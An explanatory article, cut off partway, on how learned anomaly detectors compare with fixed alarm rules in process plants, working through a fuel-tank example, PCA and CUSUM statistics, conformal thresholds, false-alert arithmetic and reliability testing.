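# Learned anomaly detection beyond fixed alarm rules in safety-critical systems, and how to validate and escalate its alerts

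## Alarms written in advance and alerts raised by a learned detector

Chemical plants, pipelines, power stations, hospitals and vehicles have alarms that go off when a measurement crosses a limit, which an engineer chose beforehand with a particular danger in mind. A learned anomaly detector is instead a statistical model that engineers fit to records of a system, mostly records of normal running. It gives each new moment or period an anomaly score, which is higher the more unusual the data are, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Such detectors are attractive because nobody has to name the fault in advance. But people find their alerts hard to act on because nobody has worked out beforehand what an alert means or what to do about it. An operator who ignores a true alert may let a vessel overflow, and one who acts on a false alert may shut down a healthy plant.

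### What the standards call an alarm

The process industries, such as oil, gas, chemicals and power, have an agreed vocabulary for alarms. The International Society of Automation issued its alarm standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it into a worldwide standard, IEC 62682, whose second edition is *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published an older British guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

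ISA-18.2, as quoted by Siemens (2021), defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, explains that the signal must reach the operator rather than an engineer or a manager. It must also indicate a problem, so a notice that a pump has stopped as planned does not qualify. If the operator does not need to respond, there should be no alarm. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that every alarm should have a defined response and be set at a level that gives the operator enough time to carry it out. American pipeline law uses a looser definition. *Control Room Management / Human Factors*, by the federal regulator PHMSA, ties an alarm to conditions "outside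 operator-defined, safety-related parameters", where "operator" means the pipeline company. Under both definitions, someone has decided which conditions warrant an alarm before it sounds.

Engineers set alarm limits in a review called rationalisation. They compare each proposed alarm with the site's alarm philosophy, a written policy on what deserves an alarm. If the proposal passes, ISA has them document its type, setpoint (the value that triggers it), cause, consequence and operator action, and then give it a priority and a class. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* puts the consequence of doing nothing near the start of the review and the limit near the end, so that engineers base the limit on the danger and the time available. It also includes "confirmation", a way for the operator to check that the alarm is true. The work is slow. It takes a team from several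 disciplines, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), and at existing plants the team often cannot tell why an alarm exists.

A trip, unlike an alarm, is an automatic protective action, such as a shutdown, that follows when a fixed condition is met. Where a site counts an alarm as protection against a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires the function to include a human response, which a trip does not need. Trips belong to safety instrumented systems, whose design IEC covers in a separate standard. They usually work, but Sudarshan and Seider (2024), in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, point out that each one causes lost production through the shutdown, maintenance and restart. Designers therefore like to place an alarm ahead of the trip, so that a person can deal with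 the problem first.

### One alarm on one tank

Suppose a fuel storage tank overflows at 20.0 metres, and a pipeline raises the level by 10 millimetres a minute. The hazard review team considers what happens if filling does not stop. Fuel spills over the rim, vapour spreads and something ignites it, much as happened at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005. According to Wolters Kluwer, an industry task group suggested after that fire that sites use layer of protection analysis, in which the team lists the safeguards against an accident and estimates how much each one reduces the accident's frequency.

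HSE distinguishes alarm functions by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that the whole chain of sensor, signal and human response fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of that probability. Under the HSE guidance, the lower class of safety alarm can be credited with a factor of at most 10, which means assuming at least one failure in ten demands. To claim more, the site has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system. If filling would otherwise exceed the limit once in ten years, an alarm of the lower class reduces overflows to one in a hundred years at best. The team thinks that is too often and adds a trip, a separate level switch that closes the inlet valve at 19.8 metres. The Buncefield investigation board had asked for this kind of independent, automatic overflow prevention in its *Recommendations on the design and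 operation of fuel storage sites*.

An operator needs perhaps 20 minutes to notice the alarm, check a second instrument, ring the sending terminal and shut the valve, so the alarm is set at 19.5 metres, which gives 30 minutes before the trip. One night the level reaches 19.5 metres and the horn sounds. Following a procedure written before the shift began, the operator acknowledges the alarm, sees on the flow meter that fuel is still coming in, closes the valve and watches the level settle.

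### An alert on the same tank

Engineers now fit a detector to a year of the tank's level, inflow, outflow, temperature and valve-position readings. During a later filling, the level gauge sticks at 14.0 metres. After half an hour the model predicts 14.3 metres but the gauge still shows 14.0, and the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values, pushes the anomaly score over the threshold. The high-level alarm will not sound while the gauge is stuck, because that gauge is its input. The detector's alert comes early, about nine hours before the real level would reach the independent switch.

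But the person who receives it has only a time, a score and, with some detectors, a list of the measurements that contributed most.

| Field | High-level alarm | Alert when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Filling has run past the planned level | Empty |
| Consequence | Overflow and possible fire | Empty |
| Setpoint | 19.5 metres | A threshold on a score with no physical unit |
| Confirmation | Second level reading, flow in | Empty |
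| Operator response | Close inlet valve, call the terminal | Empty |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes before the trip | Empty |
| Priority | High | Empty |

The mismatch could be caused by a stuck gauge, a flow meter that reads high, an open valve that sends the fuel into the neighbouring tank, a leak, or a technician who has put the gauge into test mode without telling anyone. Depending on the cause, the right response ranges from no action to an immediate stop.

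The standards already use "alert" for a notice that falls short of an alarm. In the IEC 62682 terms listed in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, an alert marks a condition that "can require evaluation when time allows", and EEMUA uses nearly the same phrase. That wording implies that somebody has already judged that the matter can wait. A learned detector's notices come without that judgment, and those for the leak and the test mode look identical. From here on, "alert" instead means a notice from a learned detector, with no predefined cause or response.

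Industry guidance says little about such notices. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 defined the term "alert" but, according to exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm*, gave no requirements or guidance for handling alerts. The EEMUA guide covers alerts under "similar, non-alarm functions" and neural networks in an appendix on intelligent fault detection.

An alarm written in advance can also rest on a calculation, so the mathematics does not separate it from a learned detector's alert. IEC 62682 includes the term "statistical alarm", for one that comes from statistical processing of one or more variables, and has a clause on model-based alarming. The tank's engineers could turn the mismatch between flow and level into an alarm by writing it up as a sign of a stuck gauge, with a response and a deadline, but only if someone had thought of the stuck gauge beforehand.

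### Where fixed rules leave gaps

The most common type of alarm compares one measurement with one limit. It misses the stuck gauge because the level and flow readings are each within their limits, and only the combination is abnormal.

Slow drift in the gauge can also make a fixed alarm sound too late. Suppose the gauge reads 2 millimetres lower each day. After 150 days it reads 300 millimetres low, and the alarm meant for 19.5 metres sounds at a true level of 19.8, just as the trip acts. An alarm on the rate of change would not catch the drift, because ordinary filling moves the level five times as far in a minute as the drift does in a day. A detector that compares the level with the flow totals can catch it, provided nobody keeps refitting the detector to recent data until the drift counts as normal.

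Faults that no reviewer thought of are the hardest gap to close. Sudarshan and Seider argue that alarm systems built from hazard reviews often fail to identify such events, and they cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, whose root cause the reviews had not identified. They are arguing for their own method, and one refinery is not enough to establish how often this happens. But their reasoning is hard to dispute, because an alarm record needs a cause and a consequence, and nobody can fill those in for an event they haven't thought of. A learned detector can help only if the fault leaves some trace in the measurements it receives.

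### Alarm floods, and why more rules do not close the gaps

Plants have already tried the obvious remedy of writing more alarms, though largely unintentionally. In ISA's magazine *InTech* in 2017, Richard Slaugenhaupt recalled that when plants used pneumatic instruments and panel boards, each new alarm took effort and money, so engineers needed a good reason to add one. Computer control made alarms almost free, and operators soon faced dozens in a single process upset.

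The result is the alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. By the usual convention, a flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five in ten minutes. In Slaugenhaupt's example, a compressor that supplies air to valves around a plant fails and sets off its own alarm. Then a dozen or more devices that depend on the air report failures, followed by the systems that depend on those devices, although the operator needed only the first alarm. Nuclear control rooms have had the same problem as they go digital. *Develop and Document a State-Based Alarm System for a Nuclear Power Plant* (Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen, 2020) puts the load during a reactor shutdown at 20 to 30 alarms in an older control room and 150 to 200 in an upgraded one. Excess alarms are still a problem. In August 2026, Automation World's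 *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* reported that the refinery achieved this cut after adopting Emerson's software, which suggests that most of its alarms had been unnecessary.

Every new rule takes up some of the same operators' attention. The IChemE Safety Centre guidance gives a target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator console, on the grounds that a person needs about that long to assess a situation, correct it and see the reading recover. That is 144 alarms a day, and a thousand extra rules that each misfire once a week would use up nearly all of them, with about 143 false alarms a day.

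Engineers can suppress alarms that follow from a known common cause, but they have to write the suppression rules too. Slaugenhaupt warns that these rules can be more complex than a safety function, because hundreds of alarms may depend on them. The number of rules grows even faster for combinations of signals. The simulated reactor that Langstrand and colleagues used has 655 process signals, which form 214,185 pairs, and engineers would have to specify a cause, consequence and response for each pair worth an alarm. Even if a plant did all this work, its alarms would cover only what its reviewers had imagined.

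### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

An anomaly score measures how far new data depart from the data used to build the model, not whether the departure matters. Langstrand and colleagues trained a model on simulated normal behaviour, including planned shutdowns, to predict from ten seconds of signals which alarms should be on. Any alarm that was on but not predicted counted as unexpected. When they simulated a coolant leak, 105 alarms came on, and the model marked 36 of them as unexpected. Only seven of the first 50 alarms were unexpected, and those seven pointed to the cause of the shutdown, which would help an operator.

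In a routine shutdown and cooldown, the same approach did worse. Nine further alarms appeared, all normal for that stage, and the model marked six as unexpected. The most likely reason is that the training runs, which came from only 20 simulator sessions, included too little of that kind of cooldown. Cooldown is a distinct operating regime, or way of running the system, and the model can mark normal alarms as unexpected when a regime is rare in its training data.

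The detector can also make the opposite error and miss a danger. If the tank's operators had bypassed the overflow switch for years, every day of training data would include the bypass, and the anomaly score would stay low even though the tank was in danger.

### Two kinds of model, and how to compare them with alarms

The detectors described so far, which are the main subject here, are open-ended. Engineers fit them to mostly normal data and give them no list of harms. A second family of models, useful for comparison, predicts a known harm. It includes hospital models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. The work of Sudarshan and Seider also belongs to this family, although their vocabulary suggests otherwise.

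Sudarshan and Seider simulate a chemical reactor with random disturbances and mark out stages between its normal region and an unsafe region. From a given state, they launch several simulated runs and note which ones reach the next stage. The probability that the state ends in the unsafe region is the sum of the probabilities of the states reached, divided by the number of runs launched. For example, if three of ten runs reach the next stage, at states with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the starting state has a probability of 0.06. They then train models to estimate this probability from temperatures and concentrations. They call the events "un-postulated" because nobody specifies the path to the unsafe region, although they define the region itself at the start. The consequence field is therefore filled in before any warning sounds. They also choose in advance a variable to adjust in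 response, but the cause field may still be blank.

This section compares fixed alarms with both families on reliability, false alarms and auditability. Reliability is the chance that a real problem produces a signal early enough for someone to act, and that the action works. Engineers can quantify this for the tank alarm because they know what counts as a demand, but for an open-ended detector someone must first decide which problems to count. False alarms are assessed by how often a signal occurs without a real problem and how much of the operators' time that takes. Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can later establish why the signal did or didn't fire, who received it, and what that person was supposed to do. An investigator can look up the tank alarm's setpoint and the reason for it in a document, but investigating a learned detector requires the model as it was that night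 and the data that went into it.

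## How a detector produces an alert, and the arithmetic of its errors

A short chain of calculations produced the alert about the stuck gauge. Nearly all learned detectors work this way, whether the model is a few lines of algebra or a large neural network. These calculations determine how often a detector gives false alarms and how hard it is to show that it will alert when it should.

### From normal data to an alert

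Engineers first choose records that represent normal running. If the selection is too narrow, the detector flags harmless changes, and if it is too wide, real faults no longer stand out. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) traces this trade-off to the founding work on multivariate process monitoring. Plant histories also cover operating conditions unevenly. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory, divided the record of a sodium test loop into 2,796 segments and classed 96.4% as steady running, 3.4% as transients, and none as startups or shutdowns. A detector fitted to that record would probably flag the next startup.

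The engineers then fit a model that gives an expected value for each reading. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, set out the rest of the chain for industrial control systems. In simplified form, with y for the measured values at time t and ŷ for the expected ones, it is:

- residual: r = y − ŷ
- score: s = g(r), where g may also use earlier residuals
- alert: whenever s > τ, the threshold

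In the tank example, the residual was −0.3 metres, and its size could serve as the score. Fifty instruments give fifty residuals, which the scoring rule g has to combine into one number. The rule also has to account for how much each instrument normally varies, since a deviation of a given size may be routine on a noisy flow meter but unusual for a steady temperature.

The choice of score determines which faults a detector can pick up. One of Blakely's detectors scores how fast each channel is changing. A constant offset in a sensor changes the difference between consecutive readings only once, when the fault begins, so it hardly affects the score. A frozen sensor scores even lower than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor always has some noise, so this detector would be a poor choice for the stuck gauge.

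### Two sensors that disagree

Suppose two temperature sensors sit on the same vessel. Engineers standardise each sensor's readings by subtracting their normal average and dividing by their normal standard deviation, then set a fixed alarm on each sensor at plus or minus 3. In the normal data, the two sensors rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day the first reads +1.5 and the second −1.5. Both are halfway to their limits, so neither alarm sounds.

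The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a combination of readings lies from the normal average, allowing for the way the readings usually move together. For two standardised sensors x and y with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

With x = 1.5, y = −1.5 and ρ = 0.9, the numerator is 2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25 = 8.55 and the denominator is 0.19, so d² is 45. If both sensors had read +1.5, d² would have been 2.4.

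To judge whether 45 is large, engineers need to know how d² behaves in normal running. If the readings follow a bell-shaped (multivariate normal) distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 13.8 in only one of every thousand normal samples. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) also takes its limits from chi-squared quantiles. A value of 45 or more would occur about twice in ten billion normal samples. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, call this kind of break in the relationship between signals a channel-correlation anomaly.

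Process engineers know the squared distance as Hotelling's T-squared, and they usually combine it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which normal data vary most. The two temperature sensors have one direction in which they move together, with a variance of 1.9, and one in which they move apart, with a variance of 0.1. On a plant with hundreds of sensors, engineers keep the few directions with the largest variances and discard the rest as noise. They then compute two statistics, which *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) writes compactly as

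T² = yᵀBΛ⁻¹Bᵀy and Q = yᵀ(I − BBᵀ)y

Here y is the vector of standardised readings, the columns of B are the directions kept, and Λ holds their variances. T-squared measures how far the readings have moved along those directions. Q, the PCA reconstruction error, measures how much of the readings those directions cannot reproduce.

If the engineers keep only the "together" direction, the readings +1.5 and −1.5 have no component along it, so T-squared is zero, its minimum. But the rebuilt readings are 0 and 0, so Q is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, above its 99.9% limit of about 1.1. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) explains that T-squared follows variation inside the known pattern, while Q responds to events that break it. A site that charts only one of them can miss faults the other would show, so monitoring systems commonly run both. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz,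 2026) does this on a simulated reactor and distillation column.

The full two-sensor detector raises an alert when x² − 1.8xy + y² exceeds 2.62. An engineer could enter this into a control system as a fixed rule, but the 1.8 came from a correlation in the data, not from a fault that someone had in mind.

### Autoencoders and forecasts

PCA can represent only straight-line relationships, but many relationships in a plant are curved. For example, the flow through a valve rises roughly with the square root of the pressure drop across it. An autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer, can represent such curves. Engineers train it to reproduce normal readings at its output, and the narrow layer forces it to compress the readings into a few numbers and then rebuild them. The score is again the reconstruction error.

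The narrow layer matters because a network with too much capacity can rebuild faulty readings as well as normal ones. In the two-sensor case, a middle layer that held two numbers could copy both readings through, so the error would be near zero even for faulty readings. Zhong and colleagues list this overgeneralisation as a common weakness of autoencoders. They describe the prototype model, which stores a limited dictionary of normal patterns, as one remedy. Reconstruction can also be insensitive to small faults. In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026), PCA and autoencoder errors on data from an olefins plant rose mainly during the major events, such as the shutdown and startup, and hardly at all during minor instabilities.

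Forecasting models predict the next reading from recent ones and use the size of the forecast error as the score. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasters that others have trained on large collections of time series, so a site with little data of its own can start detecting anomalies immediately.

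A forecaster can miss a stuck gauge if it starts each forecast from the latest reading. The tank's level rises 10 millimetres a minute, or 5 millimetres between readings taken 30 seconds apart. Each time, the model predicts 5 millimetres more than the stuck gauge shows, so the residual stays at −5 millimetres. If ordinary noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, no single reading looks odd. The residual in the original example grew to 300 millimetres because that detector totalled the inflow over half an hour.

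### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is the standard way to add up small deviations over time. For a standardised residual z, engineers compute after each reading

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + z − k)

and raise an alert when C exceeds a threshold h. In normal running z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance k pulls the sum down, and the rule never lets it fall below zero. A lasting shift larger than k pushes it up. A mirror-image version catches downward shifts.

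Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a course at the University of the Aegean, gives an example with 20 small batches of simulated readings whose average rises slightly after the tenth. A chart that judges each batch separately raises no alert. The CUSUM, with k at 0.25 and h at 5.597, raises one at the thirteenth batch. Its sum is 1.57 after the tenth batch. The next three standardised averages are 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, all below a limit of 3, but they take the sum to 3.40, 4.14 and then 6.79, which exceeds h.

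A one-sided limit of 3 standard deviations on single residuals gives a false alert about once every 740 readings and takes 44 readings on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with the same false-alert rate takes about ten, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives.

Raising h makes false alerts rarer and detection slower. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th sample. A threshold of 2 catches it 60 samples late. A threshold of 1 would be quicker but gives a false alarm at sample 112, long before anything has changed. Bourazas's formula shows how the trade works out for the stuck gauge, whose residual has shifted by one standard deviation, with a reading every 30 seconds and k at 0.5:

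| Average time between false alerts | Threshold h | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 3.5 | 3.7 minutes |
| 8.3 hours | 5.1 | 5.2 minutes |
| 1 day | 6.1 | 6.3 minutes |
| 100 days | 10.7 | 10.9 minutes |

Reducing false alerts from one a day to one in 100 days adds less than five minutes to the detection delay. Xie and colleagues explain that the shortest possible delay grows only with the logarithm of the required average time between false alarms, divided by a measure of how much the faulty data differ from normal data. Small shifts take longer to detect because they make this divisor smaller. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it is a hundred times smaller than for a shift of one standard deviation, and a CUSUM tuned to the smaller shift, with one false alert in 100 days, takes about ten and a half hours to detect it.

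The table makes a learned detector look better than it is in two ways. Mathematicians have proved that CUSUM is the fastest possible method for a given false-alarm rate, but the proof assumes that the engineer knows what the data will look like after the change. For a fault that nobody has imagined, the engineer has to guess k. Bourazas shows that if the guess has the wrong sign, an upward CUSUM that gives a false alert every 200 readings on average takes about 970 readings to respond to a small downward shift. Running both an upward and a downward chart covers both directions, but the engineer still has to guess the size and shape of the change.

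The numbers also hold only if successive residuals are independent, but in plant data a high value tends to follow another high value. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings, the same chart gives a false alert every 38 readings instead of every 200. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model and run the CUSUM on its residuals, which helps as long as that model still fits.

### Setting a threshold from normal scores

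A neural network's score doesn't follow a known distribution such as the chi-squared, so engineers often set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on the training data. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) uses the 95th percentile, which avoids tuning the threshold on the test data. That threshold would be far too low for a control room. Even if future data behaved exactly like the training data, 5% of decisions would produce a flag. At one decision every 30 seconds, that is 144 flags a day, which is the entire target load for an operator console in the IChemE Safety Centre guidance. The real figure would probably be higher, because a flexible model fits its training data more closely than later data.

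Conformal anomaly detection deals with both problems by keeping some normal data out of the training. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the basic procedure. Engineers fit the model on one part of the normal data, compute scores on the other part, the calibration set, and rank each new score among them. With n calibration scores, the p-value of a new score is

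p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The detector raises an alert when p is at or below a chosen level. The guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes a normal new moment from the calibration moments. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks highest is 1/(n + 1), whatever model produced the scores.

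The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(n + 1), when the new score is higher than all n calibration scores. A threshold of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration scores. With 500, p can never fall below about 0.2%, so a detector set to 0.1% would never raise an alert, however high the new score. With 999, it raises an alert only when the new score is higher than all of them.

With only the minimum number of calibration scores, the actual false-positive rate depends heavily on chance, because one odd moment in the calibration set can set the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, whereas a site has only one. They show how the actual rate is distributed. For 999 scores and a 0.1% threshold, the distribution is Beta(1, 999), which has an average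 of 0.1%, but about one site in seven would have a true rate above 0.2%, and one in twenty above 0.3%. More data narrow the spread. With 10,000 scores the typical error in the rate is about a third of its value, and with 100,000 about a tenth. Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets. Under one version of these, a 0.1% threshold needs about 4,600 scores.

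### When normal changes

The symmetry argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the calibration moments and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that data recorded over time often violate this requirement.

Autocorrelation is one cause. At one reading every 30 seconds, an engineer can collect 999 scores in a little over eight hours. That is enough for the formula, but the scores may all come from one night, with one feedstock and one outside temperature, and hold no more information than a few dozen independent readings. The threshold then depends on which night the engineer chose. False flags also come in runs, because whatever made one reading look odd is still there 30 seconds later.

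Drift is a larger problem. As equipment wears, seasons change and operators adjust settings, later normal data stop resembling the calibration data. Martinez Gil and colleagues show that the false-alarm probability is then at most the chosen level plus a weighted average of distances, each measuring how much the probabilities change when the new score swaps places with an old one. If the chosen level is 0.1%, an average of only 0.01 raises this upper limit to 1.1%, eleven times the chosen level. This is a worst case, and the actual rate may be lower.

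Shi and colleagues measured the effect on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal training data, which should flag 1% of later normal moments. For four of five detectors, it flagged about 80%. The fifth, which builds its rules from the plant's normal behaviour, flagged 1.3%, so the size of the error depends on the detector as well as the plant. A milder case, easier to overlook, occurred on data from another testbed, HAI. A threshold meant to give 0.5% false positives gave 2.19% with one scoring rule and 0.51% with another, although both rules used the same residuals. The rule that gave 2.19% was better at separating attacks from normal operation, so a method can rank well on a benchmark and still produce more false positives than its threshold was set to allow.

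*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) applies a conformal threshold to industrial control data and treats a change in the pattern of scores above the threshold as a warning that the model no longer suits the plant. This is a sensible way to maintain the model, but an operator who sees a sudden run of flags still can't tell from the score whether the plant has drifted or a fault has begun.

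Continually recalibrating on recent data keeps the reference current, but it can also hide a lasting fault. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that conformal p-values signal a change only for a while, because new readings look ordinary again as readings from after the change enter the reference set. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect in the SWaT data, where an updating reference partly absorbed a ten-hour attack. They tried pausing updates whenever the detector raised alerts more often than usual, which helped some detectors but did not always prevent the absorption. The slow drift of the tank gauge could be absorbed in the same way. A site has to choose between a fixed reference that goes stale and a moving one that can hide a slow fault, and no statistical method can settle that choice without an outside check, such as a technician measuring the tank by hand with a tape.

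### From a percentage to alerts per day

Blakely's detectors use data at 30-second intervals, so one that decides on every sample makes 2,880 decisions a day. If the threshold holds, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alerts a day, and 1% means about 29. Blakely fixed the 0.1% level before seeing any results and considers three a day low enough to be debatable, but leaves each site to decide what its control room can tolerate. A site should set its false-alarm budget by deciding how many false alerts it can handle, and the engineers should derive the threshold from that number.

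A false-alert rate means little without the number of decisions it applies to. One of Blakely's forecasting models scores each window of readings, so it makes about one-twentieth as many decisions as a detector that scores every sample. At 144 decisions a day, a 0.1% rate gives roughly one false alert a week. More detectors and more frequent decisions raise the total. Fifty detectors on fifty pumps, each deciding every 30 seconds at the same rate, would together produce 144 false alerts a day.

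### Why most alerts are false when faults are rare

An operator who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real, and the false-positive rate does not answer that. Bayes' rule does, by bringing in how common real events are:

precision = (chance of an event × detection rate) / (chance of an event × detection rate + chance of no event × false-positive rate)

Suppose one real event occurs in 100 days, it counts as a single decision, and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it. Over those 100 days the detector makes 288,000 decisions and produces 288 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Its precision is 0.9 / 288.9, or about 0.3%, so an operator would answer around 320 alerts for each true one.

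Even if the detector caught every event, its precision would rise only from 0.31% to 0.35%. Precision here depends mainly on the false-positive rate. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 0.9 false alerts in 100 days, a rate of about one in 320,000. A conformal threshold that strict needs 320,000 calibration scores, or 111 days of data free of real events, and the plant has a real event every 100 days.

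Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false, rather than the error rate of each decision. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares all the p-values in a batch and requires stronger evidence for an alert when the batch is large and few of the p-values are low. The false discovery rate is more relevant to operators, but detecting a rare event still requires a very small p-value. With one real event among 288,000 decisions and a target of at most half the alerts false, the event would need a p-value below about one in 576,000 to trigger an alert on its own, and the calibration set would have to cover 200 days.

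A detector with 0.3% precision can still be useful. If checking an alert takes two minutes and a missed event would destroy the plant, 320 checks may be worth making. That judgment is part of deciding how to escalate alerts.

### Grouping flags into incidents

The calculation above treats an event as one moment, but real faults last. Suppose the event lasts an hour, or 120 samples, and the detector flags 90% of them. That adds 108 true flags to the 288 false ones and raises the share of flags that are real from 0.3% to 27%. The operator still faces one real problem and up to 288 false ones. Vendors and researchers can therefore make a detector look much better by counting flags instead of events. Blakely notes that the share of disturbed instants flagged is not the same as the share of disturbances noticed.

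The incident, which groups neighbouring flags into one case, is a better unit. How much grouping helps depends on whether the false flags cluster. If they are isolated, the 288 flags remain 288 incidents and precision stays near 0.3%. If they come in runs of 12, as autocorrelation tends to make them, they form 24 incidents in 100 days, about one every four days. If the detector still catches nine events in ten, precision is 0.9 / 24.9, or 3.6%. The statistical performance is the same in both cases, but the workload differs by a factor of 12. Wide grouping can hide a real fault that starts during a run of false flags, because the fault is added to a case the operator may already have dismissed.

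Many systems also wait for several flags in a row. Vyas and Mercangöz confirm a fault only after three consecutive exceedances. If false flags occurred independently in 0.1% of samples, three in a row would begin about once in a billion samples, or once in 950 years with a sample every 30 seconds. That figure is unreliable because false flags are not independent, and a run of 12 false flags passes the test as easily as a real fault does. The rule does remove isolated glitches, but it delays confirmation by a minute.

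### How many demands it takes to prove reliability

False alerts are easier to count than missed faults, because a detector running on a healthy plant produces false alerts every week. Each real fault is a demand on the detector, so the probability of missing one corresponds to a safety alarm's probability of failure on demand.

Suppose a site wants to show with 95% confidence that its detector misses fewer than 1% of faults. If the true miss probability were 1%, the chance of no misses in n independent demands would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the site needs about 300 demands without a miss. If the detector misses one, the site needs more than 470 demands in total.

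At one event every 100 days, 300 demands take 82 years. For its lower class of safety alarm, HSE allows a more modest claim of at most one failure in ten, but even that needs 29 demands without a miss, or about eight years. The engineers would almost certainly refit the model within that time, and strictly speaking each refit produces a new detector with no record.

Engineers can gather evidence faster by creating demands artificially. For example, they could take recorded fillings of the tank, freeze the gauge reading at 300 different moments and count how often the detector fires. If it fires every time, they have good evidence that it detects stuck gauges, provided the artificial cases resemble the real ones and are not 300 copies of the same filling. This test would not show whether the detector catches a leak into the neighbouring tank.

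This method doesn't work for faults nobody has defined, which are the ones that make learned detectors attractive. The formula assumes that the test demands and the future demands come from the same population. To draw a fair sample of unknown faults, someone would need a list of them with their frequencies, and anyone with that list could write alarms for them. Blakely's nine disturbances, for example, came from a systematic hazard analysis of the test facility, which is a good source, but it means that a person had already described each of them. Results on known faults can make it plausible that a detector would catch an unknown one, but they can't supply a failure probability for a safety calculation.

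### What testing can establish for a fixed alarm

The tank's high-level alarm is much easier to test. Suppose the control system converts the gauge signal into one of 4,096 numbers. An engineer can feed in every number and confirm that the alarm sounds at 19.5 metres and above and at no lower level. A time delay or a reset rule adds cases, but the engineer can still test them all. After that, the reliability of the logic depends on whether the hardware keeps working.

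The logic is only part of the alarm. It would pass all 4,096 tests even if the alarm stayed silent because the gauge was stuck at 14.0 metres. The setpoint may also be wrong. If the sending terminal needs 40 minutes to stop pumping, an alarm that gives 30 minutes before the trip will fail every time, even if its logic is perfect. But these are known kinds of failure, so people can look for them. A technician can test the gauge against a second measurement, and manufacturers can estimate a failure rate from large numbers of similar gauges in service.

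Engineers can't test a learned detector exhaustively in the same way. The 143 channels of Blakely's sodium loop, with 4,096 possible values each, allow more than 10⁵¹⁶ combinations of readings at a single moment. This matters less for a simple model like the two-sensor rule, because an engineer can work out from its formula exactly which pairs of readings trigger it. Engineers can't do this for a deep autoencoder, although they can save its version and inputs and reproduce any score afterwards. With either model, they can establish what the detector will do with a given set of readings, but they don't know which readings an unforeseen fault will produce.

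## Tests of detectors on simulators and real plants

Researchers measure how often detectors catch faults by running them on recordings with the faulty periods marked. For three decades, most such tests in chemical engineering have used the Tennessee Eastman process, a 1993 computer simulation of an imaginary plant. Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues explain in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies* that the simulation met a need because companies rarely release data from real plants. Two studies from 2026 ran the same detectors on this simulator and on real equipment. Both found that detectors did worse on the real equipment, but their results differ on whether deep neural networks are better than simpler methods.

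### Thirty detectors on a distillation plant

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 detectors on the simulator and on a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. Twenty-six were deep-learning methods, such as autoencoders and neural forecasters, and four were simpler, including PCA. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators and records a reading every 30 seconds. The team ran it with water alone, with a mixture of butanol and water, and with a reacting mixture that yields a fuel additive. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operator errors. The operators deliberately caused any type of fault that did not occur by itself.

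The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of faulty time that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

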